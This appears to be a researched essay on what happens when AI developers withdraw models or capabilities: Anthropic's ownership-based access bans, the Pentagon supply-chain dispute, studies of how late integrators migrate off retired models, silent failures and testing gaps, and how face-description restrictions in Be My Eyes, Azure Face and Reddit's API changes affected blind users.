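In September 2025, Anthropic chose to cut off companies controlled from regions where it does not offer its services. Its terms already excluded customers in those regions, but companies based there, especially in China, were buying access through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to any organisation whose ownership puts it under control from an unsupported region, wherever it operates, including companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered there. Anthropic's reasons were that Chinese law can compel these companies to hand over data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they might use Claude to train competing models.

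The rule is clear for a wholly owned subsidiary in Singapore, but less clear further down a chain of companies. For example, a Shenzhen company might own 60% of a Singapore holding company that owns 60% of a Dublin software firm. Multiplying the shares gives the Shenzhen company 36% of the Dublin firm, which is below the threshold, but it controls the firm if a majority at each step counts as control. Anthropic's emphasis on control suggests that the Dublin firm would be cut off, but Anthropic did not explain in the announcement how it would count or check the shares.

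The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea* cited a Financial Times report that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba could be affected. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services* reported that an executive had told the Financial Times the rule might cost Anthropic revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". Anthropic accepted that rivals might win the business, so commercial advantage is a less likely motive here than in some other withdrawals.

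A year later, the regional rules were affecting individual users. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on 8 October, gave 35 days' notice of a new policy that took effect on 12 November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* reported that users described a wave of identity checks around that date. One subscriber said Anthropic revoked their access after a review had accepted a Chinese passport. Another passed a review on 31 October but lost the account after a second one on 12 November. Others kept their accounts after showing Chinese passports.

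The results may be mixed because the check and the rule concern different things. Anthropic's rule is about where people live and who owns their company. It does not ban Chinese citizens, and a passport can't show whether its holder lives in Toronto or Beijing. But the users' reports don't establish where they were, so some of the closures may have been correct. Anthropic had not published total numbers of checks or closures by 12 November, so nobody outside the company can estimate how often it makes mistakes.

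Claude's ban on minors seems to predate September 2026, when The AI Downside reported, based on a Hacker News thread with a similar title, that Anthropic had just made Claude unavailable to minors. An earlier version of Anthropic's terms already required consumers to be at least 18, and the later version kept that minimum. The company's help page from May describes the system of flagged accounts and Yoti age checks. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, also gave 18 as the minimum age in *Claude*. Most likely users noticed an existing rule, perhaps because Anthropic was enforcing it more visibly. Character.AI, by contrast, shut out minors whom it had previously allowed.

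Stricter enforcement of an old age limit still cuts off a 16-year-old who had been using Claude for homework, but only from Anthropic's consumer services. Integrators may serve minors if they add safeguards, comply with child-protection law and disclose that users are talking to an AI. The same teenager could therefore lose the Claude app but use the same model through a school's tutoring software.

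During the US military's dispute with Anthropic, the government cut off a group of users, although the company was willing to keep selling. The Pentagon wanted to use AI models "for any lawful purpose", and Anthropic wanted exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company would be labelled a supply-chain risk. According to TechInformed's *Pentagon labels Anthropic a supply chain risk after safeguards dispute*, Hegseth's post barred every contractor, supplier or partner of the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic" and allowed up to six months to move away from its services.

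Read literally, that would have cut off a company that sold boots to the army and used Claude to answer its email. Willkie's *Anthropic Designated a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a law firm's note to contractors, pointed out that neither directive cited a legal authority, and that the likely basis was a statute letting the department exclude designated systems from its procurement. Anthropic replied on 27 February that this statute could reach only the use of Claude in the department's own contracts. According to Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, the formal letter that arrived on 4 March was limited in the same way. ARY News' *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk* likewise reported that contractors could keep using Claude for other work. In the five days before the letter, contractors had only Hegseth's post and Anthropic's objection to go by, and a cautious one might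 well have begun to drop Claude altogether.

In its narrow form, this cut avoids the identification problem that caused the nationality order to fail. Anthropic can't tell which requests belong to a military contract, but the contractor can, and the contractor is responsible for complying. Separating the work may still be difficult for the contractor, because the same engineers may use the same coding tool for civilian and military products on the same day. Anthropic challenged the designation in federal court, and the case was still open in June when the export order arrived.

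## What breaks in software built on the model?

Most software relies on libraries, collections of ready-made code that other people maintain. When maintainers plan to remove a function from a library, they usually deprecate it first, which means they mark it as obsolete but leave it working for a while. Programmers whose code uses the function see a warning. Years before anyone sold access to a language model, researchers found that many programmers do nothing in response to these warnings.

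*How Do Developers React to API Deprecation?* (Robbes, Lungu and Röthlisberger, 2012) traced deprecations through more than 2,600 projects written in Squeak and Pharo, two dialects of the Smalltalk programming language. For the typical deprecation, only 20% of the projects that used the obsolete code removed it. Many of the others were dormant or dead, but even among active projects the figure was only 40%. The first project typically took two weeks to respond, and in a quarter of cases it took 12 weeks or more.

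Of 94 obsolete functions that the researchers checked, 38 had no warning message naming a specific replacement. Maintainers rarely knew who was using their code. In one mailing list exchange, a programmer asked what had happened to several components that an application needed. A maintainer replied that they had been removed because nobody had answered an earlier message asking whether anyone still used them.

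*On the reaction to deprecation of clients* (Sawant, Robbes and Bacchelli, 2017) repeated the research on 25,357 projects that used at least one of five popular Java libraries. For four of the libraries, most projects never moved to a newer version. Among projects that did move and were using something obsolete, only 16% to 22% fixed every obsolete call, depending on the library. Nearly all of them added new calls to functions that already carried a deprecation warning. According to *To react, or not to react* (Sawant, Robbes and Bacchelli, 2019), Java's designers had noticed that nobody took the warnings seriously.

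The old library was a file the programmer could keep, and it would go on working. Updating takes time and can introduce new faults, so a small team with a working product might sensibly keep using the old version.

Programmers who use a service that runs on someone else's computers have no copy to fall back on when it changes. *A First Look at the Deprecation of RESTful APIs* (2020), a paper on web services, cites research on 11 such services, which found that deleted operations drew the strongest reactions from programmers on the question site Stack Overflow. An integrator that uses a closed model has no copy either, so every request fails on the shutdown date.

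The developer also decides how long integrators have to prepare. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) compares the policies of three large developers. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its generally available models and three months for specialised variants, but as little as two weeks for previews. Anthropic promises at least 60 days for public models. Google publishes the earliest possible shutdown dates for its generally available Gemini models and gives at least two weeks' notice for previews.

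### How late integrators move

Kim then measured how integrators use that time. The study covers full retirement, so it is only indirect evidence about partial withdrawal, but it is the first to count responses across thousands of applications.

Kim searched GitHub, a code-sharing site, for commits (saved changes to a program) whose messages named a retired model or endpoint alongside a word such as "deprecated" or "migrate". The search found 22,555 commits from 17,703 projects, dated between 2024 and September 2026. Of these, 5,139 matched a retirement that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had announced, and 3,933 of those matches concerned models that were already shut down.

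A keyword search also picks up irrelevant commits, so two coders independently read a sample of 300 matches. They agreed closely on most questions and judged only 62% of the matches to be moves away from a retired model. The rest included updates to lists of models and programs that were moving to the model just before it was shut down. False matches were more common before shutdown dates than after them, and Kim corrected the estimates for this.

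With the correction, an estimated 82% of migrations (95% confidence interval 79% to 84%) happened after the model was shut down. In the uncorrected data, the median commit came 39 days after shutdown and 158 days after the announcement.

A late migration doesn't always mean that users had a broken product. The coders classed only 40% of the genuine migrations after shutdown as production repairs, which fix something that has stopped working in a live product. Another 45% looked like planned changes, with no mention of breakage, and 14% only tidied up lists of models. Some of the programs may not have been in use at the time. Since 82% of genuine migrations came after shutdown, about a third of all genuine migrations were production repairs made after shutdown, if the sample is representative. That is a better estimate of the damage than the headline figure, though it may be somewhat low because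 some programmers may not have mentioned the fault.

The late fixes also came slowly. Only 9% arrived within a week of shutdown, and 55% within three months. Popular projects did no better than obscure ones. Experience didn't make projects more punctual either. The 85 projects that went through more than one retirement were late 73% of the time both at the first and afterwards, though their median delay fell from 45 days to 22.

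After a developer retired a model, only 8% of integrators' genuine migrations that named a destination went to another company, so developers have little commercial reason to give longer notice.

### Does longer notice help?

Kim's figures suggest that longer notice reduces late migrations. Anthropic gave between 60 and 114 days' notice of its retirements, and an estimated 89% of migrations away from its models were late. OpenAI gave a year's notice before it closed the Assistants API, an endpoint for building chat assistants, and only 13% of those migrations were late.

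Kim fitted a logistic regression across all the retirements to predict the odds of a late migration (the chance that it is late divided by the chance that it isn't) from the logarithm of the notice period. The coefficient was −1.36, so tripling the notice period multiplies the predicted odds by 3^−1.36, or about 0.22.

If 88% of migrations are late when integrators get 60 days, the odds of a late migration are 0.88 ÷ 0.12, or about 7.3. With 180 days, the odds fall to 7.3 × 0.22, or about 1.6, so 62% are late. With a year, which is about 6.1 times as long as 60 days, the odds fall to about 0.63 and the late share to 39%.

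The actual retirements fit this curve rather loosely. The last column below pools Kim's uncorrected figures for retirements with about the same notice.

| Notice period | Late share from the formula | Late share in comparable retirements |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 88% (assumed) | 86% (five Anthropic retirements, 60 to 76 days) |
| 180 days | 62% | About 80% (four OpenAI retirements, 179 to 183 days) |
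| 365 days | 39% | 14% (the Assistants API) |

Extending notice from two months to six made little difference in these cases. Most of the apparent benefit of longer notice comes from the Assistants API, whose users had to rewrite part of their programs, while most people who leave a retired model only have to change its name. That extra work may have led them to plan ahead regardless of the notice period. When Kim compared whole retirements instead of individual commits, there were only 13, and the correlation between longer notice and fewer late migrations was moderate and not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

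This association doesn't prove that longer notice makes integrators act on time. The effect of notice is hard to separate from differences between the companies, because Anthropic's notices were all short, OpenAI's were mostly long, and the two may have different kinds of customers. I would expect a year to help more than 60 days, but I wouldn't treat 39% as a forecast.

Google's retirement of Gemini 2.0 Flash shows how integrators respond when a shutdown date moves. In early March 2026, Google postponed the shutdown from 31 March to 1 June. From February through July, integrators made a steady 23 to 29 commits a week to move off the model, with no rush before either date and no surge in repairs afterwards. By contrast, in the week after Anthropic shut down Claude 3.5 Haiku, integrators made 25 times as many fixes as in a normal week.

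A notice also has to reach someone who can act on it. The email goes to the account that created the API key, which may belong to a contractor. Several programmers in the study learned of a retirement from the error message.

Kim could see only public commits whose messages named the retired model. Projects that broke and never recovered are missing, which makes the damage look smaller. On the other hand, a team that switched models in time but deleted the old name months later counts as late. Companies like the six-person firm that sells the intake tool usually keep their code private, so the study provides little evidence about them.

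### How the programs failed

In the most obvious failure, the endpoint returned an error that the model did not exist, and the feature stopped working. One program that wrote outreach messages could still find people to contact, but every draft failed.

In 8% of the genuine migrations (14 of 180), the failure was silent. Programmers often write exception handlers, which catch errors so that the program doesn't crash. When the model disappeared, these handlers turned the error into an apologetic chat message, an empty result or a switch to demonstration data. One program that identified breeds from photographs "always returned 'Golden Retriever'". Another team found that its AI analysis had been failing for weeks after the Gemini shutdown. The true share of silent failures is probably above 8%, because a failure that nobody has noticed doesn't lead to a commit.

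Sometimes changing the model's name was not enough, because the new model rejected a setting that the old one had accepted, such as the limit on answer length. About 7.5% of the commits mentioned such changes. Anthropic's removal of the three randomness settings in October would cause the same failure even if no model were retired.

The coders agreed that pinning was the immediate cause of failure in 6 of 118 migrations. A programmer pins a model by requesting a dated version so that its behaviour stays the same. This protects the program from unannounced updates, but only until the developer retires that version.

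Most repairs were small, although 94% of migrations meant editing the program's source code instead of a settings file. The amount of work depended on how the program used the model:

| How the program used the model | Files changed (median) | Lines added (median) | Late migrations (uncorrected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent it prompts and used the answers | 2 | 6 | 73% |
| Let it operate tools | 5 | 63 | 72% |
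| Gave it documents retrieved by a search | 7 | 155 | 58% |
| Used a fine-tuned version | 14 | 693 | 65% |

Fine-tuning is extra training on the integrator's own examples. It doesn't carry over to a replacement model, so the integrator has to start again. Integrators with the most work to do were not much more punctual than the others.

Some integrators send all their requests through an abstraction layer, software that lets the programmer swap one model for another. Only 3% of migrations took place in programs that already had a layer, and 70% of those were late, against 72% of migrations without one. A layer doesn't warn programmers that a model is about to be withdrawn. Kim concludes that the layer makes the repair smaller, but the median change was larger in programs with a layer (four files and 20 lines) than in programs without one (two files and eight lines). Many of the programs without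 a layer were probably very simple, which would hide any reduction in work.

### Why a partial withdrawal is harder to notice

Nobody appears to have published a comparable count for partial withdrawals. Kim's method would miss most cases, because it searches for the name of a retired model and a partial withdrawal leaves the name in use. A programmer who works around a new filter might describe the change only as "fix empty summaries". The effects on software therefore have to be inferred from what happens when models are retired, from how the barriers work and from research on replacing one model with another.

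The main difference between full and partial withdrawal is that failures after a partial withdrawal are harder to notice. If the developer retired the model behind the clinic's intake tool, the summaries would stop and someone would soon call the software firm. If the developer blocked only questions about dangerous doses, the summaries would keep arriving without their warnings, and an alarm that counts errors would not go off. Silent failures were a small minority in Kim's sample, where the whole model had been withdrawn, but they are likely to make up a much larger share when most requests still work.

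A capability cut with a fallback also replaces one model with a mixture of two. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar et al., 2026) tested Fable 5 in Claude Code on a standard set of 89 tasks and left the fallback to Opus 4.8 switched on, because that is what an organisation would deploy. Its scores therefore describe the pair of models, not Fable 5 alone. Similarly, an integrator that switches on the fallback requests one model but gets another whenever a filter triggers.

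The mixture can also change during a conversation. According to Anthropic, the API keeps a conversation on the fallback model for only about an hour, and doesn't guarantee even that, so the original model may return at any time. The first answer from the fallback model contains a marker showing the handover. When later requests go straight to the fallback model, no model refuses them, so the answers have no marker. A program that looks only for the marker would count one weaker answer where there were ten, so the integrator has to check the name of the model that produced each answer.

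If an integrator uses the default fallback, Anthropic picks the replacement model for each type of refusal and may change its choice. A product tested with one pair of models could then end up running on another. The integrator can avoid this by naming its own fallback models, but then it has to update the list as models are retired.

Filters can change from one day to the next, which makes faults hard to reproduce. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model the day after Fable 5's launch, but got a normal answer by the time the article came out. If a customer had reported the fault on Wednesday, a programmer who tried the question later that week would have found nothing wrong. Fortune (2026) reported a wave of complaints earlier in the year about changes to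 Claude Code that Anthropic had introduced quietly and that developers said had made the tool worse.

Partial withdrawals can also reach more programs than a retirement does. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) tracked sales of models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where integrators can switch models easily. Developers typically announced a version's retirement 11 months after its launch, when its share of revenue was about a fortieth of its peak, and stopped serving it after 16 months. By then, most customers who could easily leave had already left. Anthropic tightened Fable 5's cybersecurity filter 22 days after launching the model, while programmers were still building it into their products. Zhang and colleagues note that large companies with carefully tested systems probably move more slowly than OpenRouter's customers, so a retirement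 may still affect many of them.

### Would testing catch the loss?

Careful integrators run regression tests, sending a fixed set of inputs through the program after each change to check that the results are still right. In Kim's data, only 4.5% of commit messages mentioned such tests or any other evaluation of the model. Integrators also tend to run these tests when they change their own code, so they have no particular reason to run them after the developer changes a filter.

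Tests can miss a lost ability even when developers run them. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence, from upgrades between three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. These were ordinary replacements, not partial withdrawals, but in both cases an ability can disappear while the model as a whole still works well. Xu and Wu asked each model 900 questions in science, mathematics and instruction-following, 50 times each. They counted performance on a question as reliably worse if the success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the fall was statistically significant.

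Every upgrade reliably improved performance on some questions and reliably worsened it on others, in all three sets of questions. Even when the average score rose, performance reliably worsened on 4.4% to 8.3% of the questions. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, the score on the knowledge questions rose from 63.4% to 65.7%, but the score on the 57 medical questions among them fell from 71.3% to 68.1%. A firm selling a medical product would have missed that drop if it checked only the overall score. The medical sample is small, though, and the next model more than made up the loss.

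The 50 repetitions matter because a language model can answer the same question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next. Xu and Wu also simulated a smaller test in which each model answered each question once. A single try can't show statistically that performance on any one question has changed. The smaller test caught only 87 (43%) of the 202 reliable losses, and half of the 175 changes it found from a right answer to a wrong one were not reliable losses. An integrator that tests each question only once would therefore miss more than half of the real losses and spend much of its time on false alarms.

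These rates are probably higher than most integrators would see, because Xu and Wu deliberately chose question sets that the models sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. They also tested only one company's models. If a test suite included a blocked question, a complete block would be easier to detect than a drop in quality, because that question would fail nearly every time.

A company's tests often wouldn't show that a model had lost an ability its software uses. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes how the software company Tursio built a set of 110 test questions from its customers' real queries. If a withdrawn ability affected one query in 100, and the questions were a random sample, there would be a 33% chance that none of them touched it (0.99¹¹⁰). Instead of sampling at random, Tursio sensibly favoured queries that had caused trouble before, but such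 questions are unlikely to test an ability that has always worked.

Tursio, whose product turns plain-English questions into database queries, had to replace its model twice. OpenAI gave a year's notice for the first model, GPT-4-32k, and three months for its replacement, GPT-4.5-preview. With the old prompts, GPT-4.5-preview passed 97.3% of Tursio's tests and GPT-4.1, the next replacement, passed 98%. Most of the failures were subtle. When a user asked about something "over time", GPT-4.1 might leave out the instruction to sort the results by date, and both models made up column names. GPT-4.5-preview sometimes added a remark such as "could not find", which a person would understand but Tursio's software couldn't process. A trained refusal would cause the same trouble because it is also ordinary prose.

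Xu and Wu compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5 on instruction-following questions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower when answers had to match the required format exactly, but the gap was only 0.04 points when the scoring ignored small differences in format. A program that needs the exact format could therefore fail more often with GPT-5.6 Sol, while someone reading the answers in a chat window would have noticed almost no difference.

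### Can integrators rewrite their way out?

Tursio's engineers rewrote their prompts for GPT-4.1 with more explicit instructions, and the new version passed every test. But the engineers could see those tests while revising the prompts, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how the prompts handle questions outside the suite. Tripathi and colleagues similarly warn that regression tests protect only the current workload.

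*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how Verint, a company that sells customer-service software, replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. The system uses a company's documents to answer questions, and its answers must follow a strict XML format that includes a flag for "I don't know". Verint ruled out two open models from OpenAI because they couldn't keep to the format consistently. It then tried several ways of adapting its prompt to one of the remaining candidates, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, by hand and with automatic tools, but none was clearly better than the prompt it had written for Claude.

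Two of the automatically written prompts produced more correct answers on Verint's own test questions, but the share of "I don't know" replies rose from 2.1% to 6.4% with one and 7.5% with the other. Verint prefers "I don't know" to a wrong answer, and that preference could hide a partial withdrawal. If a filter or a weaker fallback model stopped answering questions on one subject, the replies could still arrive in valid XML with the flag set, and the only sign would be a small rise in "I don't know" replies, which the company regards as fairly harmless.

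Rewriting a prompt helps when the model still has the ability but the old wording no longer brings it out. It can also remove wording that sets off a filter by accident, such as the field name "reasoning" in the intake tool. If the developer has blocked the subject itself, the integrator needs another model for that part of the work. Verint ended up with two models even in an ordinary replacement, because none of its five finalists could both process files and run in every region where it had customers. It chose Qwen3-32B for most of the work and Nova 2 Lite for files, so its engineers now have to test two models instead of one, each with its own retirement date.

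## What happens to blind and disabled users, and do exemptions protect them?

If a blind person's phone stops describing photographs, their only real substitute may be to ask someone who can see, and without that help they miss the information. Verint, by contrast, could compare several other models and pick two when it had to replace its model.

The best recent figures on this reliance come from the American Foundation for the Blind. For *The AI Quagmire* (2026), Silverman, Whistler and colleagues surveyed 1,735 American adults between July and October 2025, of whom 1,070 had a disability or health condition. In *Innovation for Access* (2026), Hanuschock and Silverman analyzed the answers about assistive technology in more detail. Among the blind and low-vision participants, 79% used AI to describe pictures or read text aloud. Of those users, 51% did so at least once a day, compared with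 9% of the sighted people who used the same kind of tool. Reading text was the most common use (93%), and more than three-quarters also used it for photos, for scenes, or to identify things such as the contents of a can. Everyone in the survey already used AI at least occasionally, and 40% had a master's degree or a doctorate, so reliance among blind Americans in general is probably lower.

Asking another person for help has its own drawbacks. One blind participant had to take an English test on a computer to win a contract. The test displayed a stern warning against having other applications open, so the participant closed their screen reader (software that reads the screen aloud) and hired a friend to click the buttons. A user of an AI describer told the American Foundation for the Blind that it added "another layer of dignity" because it did jobs that normally needed a sighted helper.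 But people don't always prefer AI. For sensitive documents, 60% of the users in the 2025 survey would choose AI over a human reader if the tool neither saved nor shared the images. Only 17% of the disabled users would if the images went to a technology company.

Blind users also have trouble noticing when a description gets worse. In the same survey, 21% of them said a mistake by the AI had hurt them, compared with 9% of sighted users. One user asked for the directions on a tube of ointment, and the AI told them to chew four tablets twice a day. That mistake was obvious, but a wrong dose on a bottle of pills might not have been. Disabled users nonetheless rated the descriptions as more accurate than nondisabled users did. Silverman and colleagues suspect this is because they cannot check the descriptions against the picture. If a developer weakened the model without announcing it, or a fallback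 replaced it, the people who used it most would be among the last to find out.

### Three removals and three exceptions

In 2022 and 2023, Microsoft, OpenAI and the discussion site Reddit each removed something that blind people used, and each made some exception for them. Reddit's case doesn't involve a model, but the makers of the affected apps relied on another company's API, as integrators do.

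| | Microsoft's Azure Face | OpenAI's model in Be My Eyes | Reddit's API |
|---|---|---|---|
| What went | Guesses about emotion, gender, age, smile, hair, facial hair and makeup | Descriptions of faces, then of any photo with a face in it | Free access for apps that use a lot of data |
| Reason | Doubtful science, privacy, discrimination | Privacy, biometric law, unwelcome remarks about people | Heavy users should pay |
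| Notice | None for new customers, just over a year for existing ones | None | A few weeks |
| Exception | Microsoft's own app for blind people | The Be My Eyes app, except in Illinois | Non-commercial apps made for accessibility |
| Result | The app kept the technology | Face descriptions returned in September 2023 | At least three apps survived, while popular ones closed |

On 21 June 2022, Microsoft announced that Azure Face, its cloud service for analysing faces in pictures, would stop estimating people's emotions and personal attributes. The company kept the technology for Seeing AI, its own app that describes the world to blind people. New customers lost the feature on the day of the announcement, and existing ones had until 30 June 2023, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for Facial Recognition* (2022). Fortune reported that month that employers had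 used this sort of technology to monitor job applicants during interviews, and that academics had criticised it for years. Microsoft said that experts do not agree on what an emotion is, that the link between expression and feeling varies between regions and groups of people, and that customers could misuse the results to discriminate.

Only some of Microsoft's reasons support that exception. The worry about misuse does, because an employer who rejects applicants for looking nervous can do a lot of harm, while a blind man who wants to know whether his daughter is smiling in a photo does hardly any. The scientific doubt applies to both. If software can't reliably tell what people feel from their faces, it will mislead the father too, and he can't look at the photo to check. Microsoft said only that the features could be valuable in "controlled accessibility scenarios". The case for describing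 a smile or a beard is much stronger than the case for naming a mood, because a smile or a beard is at least visible.

Microsoft has since softened the removal. As of May 2026, it had fully retired only the emotion and gender attributes, according to Microsoft's *What is the Azure Face service?*. Customers with a responsible use for the other attributes could email the Face team to request access.

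### How Be My Eyes lost faces and got them back

Be My Eyes is an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers. In March 2023 the company began testing Be My AI, an assistant that sends a user's photo to OpenAI's GPT-4 and returns a description. By September, 16,000 testers were requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023).

Jonathan Mosen, a blind man who ran an employment agency in New Zealand, was an early tester of the assistant. The Deccan Herald reported in July that he had used it to work out which hotel bathroom dispenser held shampoo and which held conditioner. Then it stopped describing people's faces to him, with the explanation that they had been obscured for privacy. Mosen thought he should have the same information as a sighted person.

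OpenAI had found that the model could recognise some people, mainly public figures. Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at the company, warned that it might also misidentify someone on the verge of fame. Illinois and Europe require companies to get people's consent before using their biometric data, such as faceprints, so a public release could bring legal trouble. OpenAI also worried about how the model would describe a person's gender or emotional state.

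In September the app went from blurring faces to refusing any picture that contained one, so users also lost descriptions of everything else in the picture. David Redmond, who wrote about the change for an Irish organisation for blind people, learned of it when a colleague couldn't get a photo described. After the block ended, the assistant described for Redmond a photo of a young man beside a lake, with a boat on the water and misty mountains behind. A week earlier it would have refused to describe any of it. Be My Eyes' *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023), the company's statement of 18 September, acknowledged that users could no longer easily check their own appearance or enjoy family photos. Some had heard descriptions of their children for the first time through the assistant.

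Redmond described furious Facebook groups where some people blamed Be My Eyes. The decision about faces was largely OpenAI's, although Be My Eyes said that both companies had to follow the same privacy laws. Be My Eyes had built OpenAI's model into its app, so it was the company users knew. Its statement sided with users and warned that the app might break in other ways while the two companies looked for a solution.

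Face descriptions came back the next morning, shortly after Be My Eyes updated its privacy policy. The chief executive confirmed to Redmond that the feature was working but didn't explain why. The anger may have made the companies act faster, but the new policy suggests that they had also been working on the legal problem. This was one of the few withdrawals with a human fallback already in place, because users could still call a volunteer from inside the app during the outage. The volunteer could describe faces, but users once again had to show their family photos to a stranger.

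The restored version could tell users less than a sighted person could. OpenAI said it was designing safeguards that would let Be My Eyes describe people's features without naming them. More generally, it had trained the model to refuse requests to identify people in photos, state traits such as age or race, or guess at things a picture can't show. In OpenAI's own tests, the model refused more than 98% of requests to identify someone. Be My Eyes began opening the assistant to all its iPhone users on 25 September, as the tester Andy Lane (2023) announced in *Exciting news! Be My Eyes is going live with Be My AI*.

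In August 2026, Be My Eyes' help page *Using Be My AI* still described the same compromise. The assistant describes faces but doesn't identify anyone or give detailed information about them. For users in Illinois it doesn't describe faces at all, because the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act has cost companies hundreds of millions of dollars in lawsuits. Be My Eyes believes its descriptions comply with the act, but it keeps the block to protect the service for the millions of blind people who live elsewhere.

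The legal risk has probably fallen since 2023. *Identifiable to Whom?* (Ferrero, 2025) traces how the Illinois legislature, the state's Supreme Court and a federal appeals court all sided with companies between 2023 and 2024, largely for the first time. In *Zellmer v. Meta*, the appeals court dismissed a man's claim because the company could not have used its scan of his face to identify him. Be My Eyes could make a similar argument, but it isn't certain to win, because that court covers western states and its rulings don't bind judges in Illinois. The model inside the app could also identify some people until OpenAI trained it to refuse. Meanwhile, a blind woman in Chicago can't get a description of her own face, even though her request doesn't affect anyone else's privacy.

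### Reddit's exemption and the people who moderated r/Blind

Reddit's own website and iPhone app worked badly with screen readers. Most blind users therefore read the site through other developers' apps, according to *Blind people may be unable to use Reddit from July*, a 2023 post on AppleVis, a site for blind users of Apple products. Some of these apps, such as RedditForBlind and Luna for Reddit, were made for blind people. Others, such as Apollo and BaconReader, were general apps that worked well with screen readers.

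Reddit planned to start charging for heavy use of its API in July 2023. The developer of Apollo, a third-party Reddit app, expected a bill of about $20 million a year. The moderators of r/Blind, Reddit's forum for blind people, protested, and within days Reddit offered an exemption. It told The Verge that it had approached "select developers of non-commercial apps that address accessibility needs". At least three apps received exemptions: RedReader, Dystopia and Luna.

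Two conditions accounted for most of the exclusions. According to Android Authority, an exempt app had to be non-commercial and have accessibility as its main purpose. Apollo and BaconReader met neither condition, regardless of how many blind people used them. The Verge's *Why disabled users joined the Reddit blackout* distinguished accessibility apps from apps with accessibility features, and Reddit didn't answer The Verge's request to clarify how it decided which apps qualified. The moderators of r/Blind asked Reddit to define an "accessibility-focused app" and said that it refused.

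The exemption also provided no money for accessibility work. A user called MostlyBlindGamer told Reddit's chief executive that the company charged what it thought was a fair price for its data but expected outside developers to make its site accessible for free. The moderators had a similar complaint. They welcomed Reddit's plans to improve its own apps but wanted the company to give its staff enough time for the work. When Reddit invited them to help with testing, they asked whether it would be contract work and had not received an answer when they spoke to The Verge.

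The first results of the exemptions were poor. After Reddit updated its app around the start of July, the moderators reported new bugs and said nobody could log in to RedReader, one of the exempt apps. They concluded that blind people could no longer moderate r/Blind and that its sighted moderators would have to do part of the work. They also argued that Reddit should have provided access itself, even if RedReader had worked perfectly, because it had chosen to remove the other apps.

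Reddit defended the new prices by saying that 98% of apps would keep free access and that moderators took 93% of their actions on desktop computers or in Reddit's own apps (Fortune, 2023). Like Anthropic's figure for blocked sessions, these percentages can hide harm to a small group. Blind moderators are such a small share of all moderators that every one of them could have relied on third-party apps without noticeably changing the 93% figure.

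### What the privacy argument justifies

The people in a blind user's photographs have interests too, and most of them never gave consent. Redmond, who was delighted with the assistant, admitted that it had once called someone's hair messy and had once given him a person's name without his asking. A sighted passer-by may also think someone's hair is messy but does not keep a picture, whereas Be My Eyes sends each picture to OpenAI for processing and by default keeps unsaved ones for 30 days.

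Companies can also use accessibility to win acceptance for a technology that people would otherwise resist. In February 2026, Biometric Update's *Meta plans launch of facial recognition to smart glasses* reported on an internal Meta document about glasses that would recognise people and tell the wearer about them. Meta had planned to release the feature first at a conference for the blind and later to the public. Tech Policy Press called this use of disability rights a "Trojan horse". Blind people might well benefit from such glasses, but an exemption designed as a first step to a general launch does not protect strangers from being identified by anyone who wears them.

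Redmond compared the question to guide dogs. Society decided long ago that a blind passenger's right to bring a guide dog into a taxi outweighs the driver's objection to animals. It hasn't yet decided whether a blind person's interest in knowing what people look like outweighs those people's objection to having software analyse their faces. The comparison helps, but people may not know that software is analysing their faces, whereas the driver knows about the dog.

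Separating description from identification resolves much of the disagreement, and Be My Eyes tried to do this in its statement. An app that says the woman across the table has grey hair and is smiling tells its user roughly what a sighted stranger would see, while an app that gives her name tells the user more than a stranger would know. The case for blocking names is strong, and it would have justified a filter on them. But in September 2023, users also lost descriptions of people, along with descriptions of everything else in the photo. The harder cases lie in between, since sighted people do recognise their friends. OpenAI hoped to find a way for blind people to do the same one day, and left open whether visually impaired people should get special consideration in such decisions.

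### Who falls outside an exemption?

Microsoft, OpenAI and Reddit exempted particular products, so disabled people kept the capability only if they used one of them. This gives each company a say over which accessibility apps survive. In 2022, Microsoft named only its own app, Seeing AI. A small firm building a rival on Azure Face would now have to be a managed Microsoft customer or partner, then request the limited features by email, and it still couldn't get the emotion guesses. Nothing suggests that Microsoft has turned down a competitor, but it would decide on any such request.

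The conditions for an exemption can also exclude the tools that blind people rely on most. Reddit required apps to be non-commercial. Be My Eyes uses money from corporate customers to keep its assistant free, and Seeing AI belongs to Microsoft, so it isn't clear that either would have met that condition.

Many disabled people use ordinary tools that aren't labelled as accessible. When OpenAI's model first appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, some users who uploaded photos got a message that a "privacy blur" hid the faces, and blind users got the same blur as everyone else. By early 2024, according to the American Foundation for the Blind's *GPT-4 Image Recognition* (2024), blind people could also add the model to NVDA, a screen reader for Windows, and pay for it through their own OpenAI accounts. To OpenAI, those requests would look much like any other programmer's. One participant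 in the 2025 survey relied on ChatGPT, through Apple's voice assistant Siri, to describe the pictures in an automated job test. The descriptions kept changing, and the participant thought this might be why they didn't get the job.

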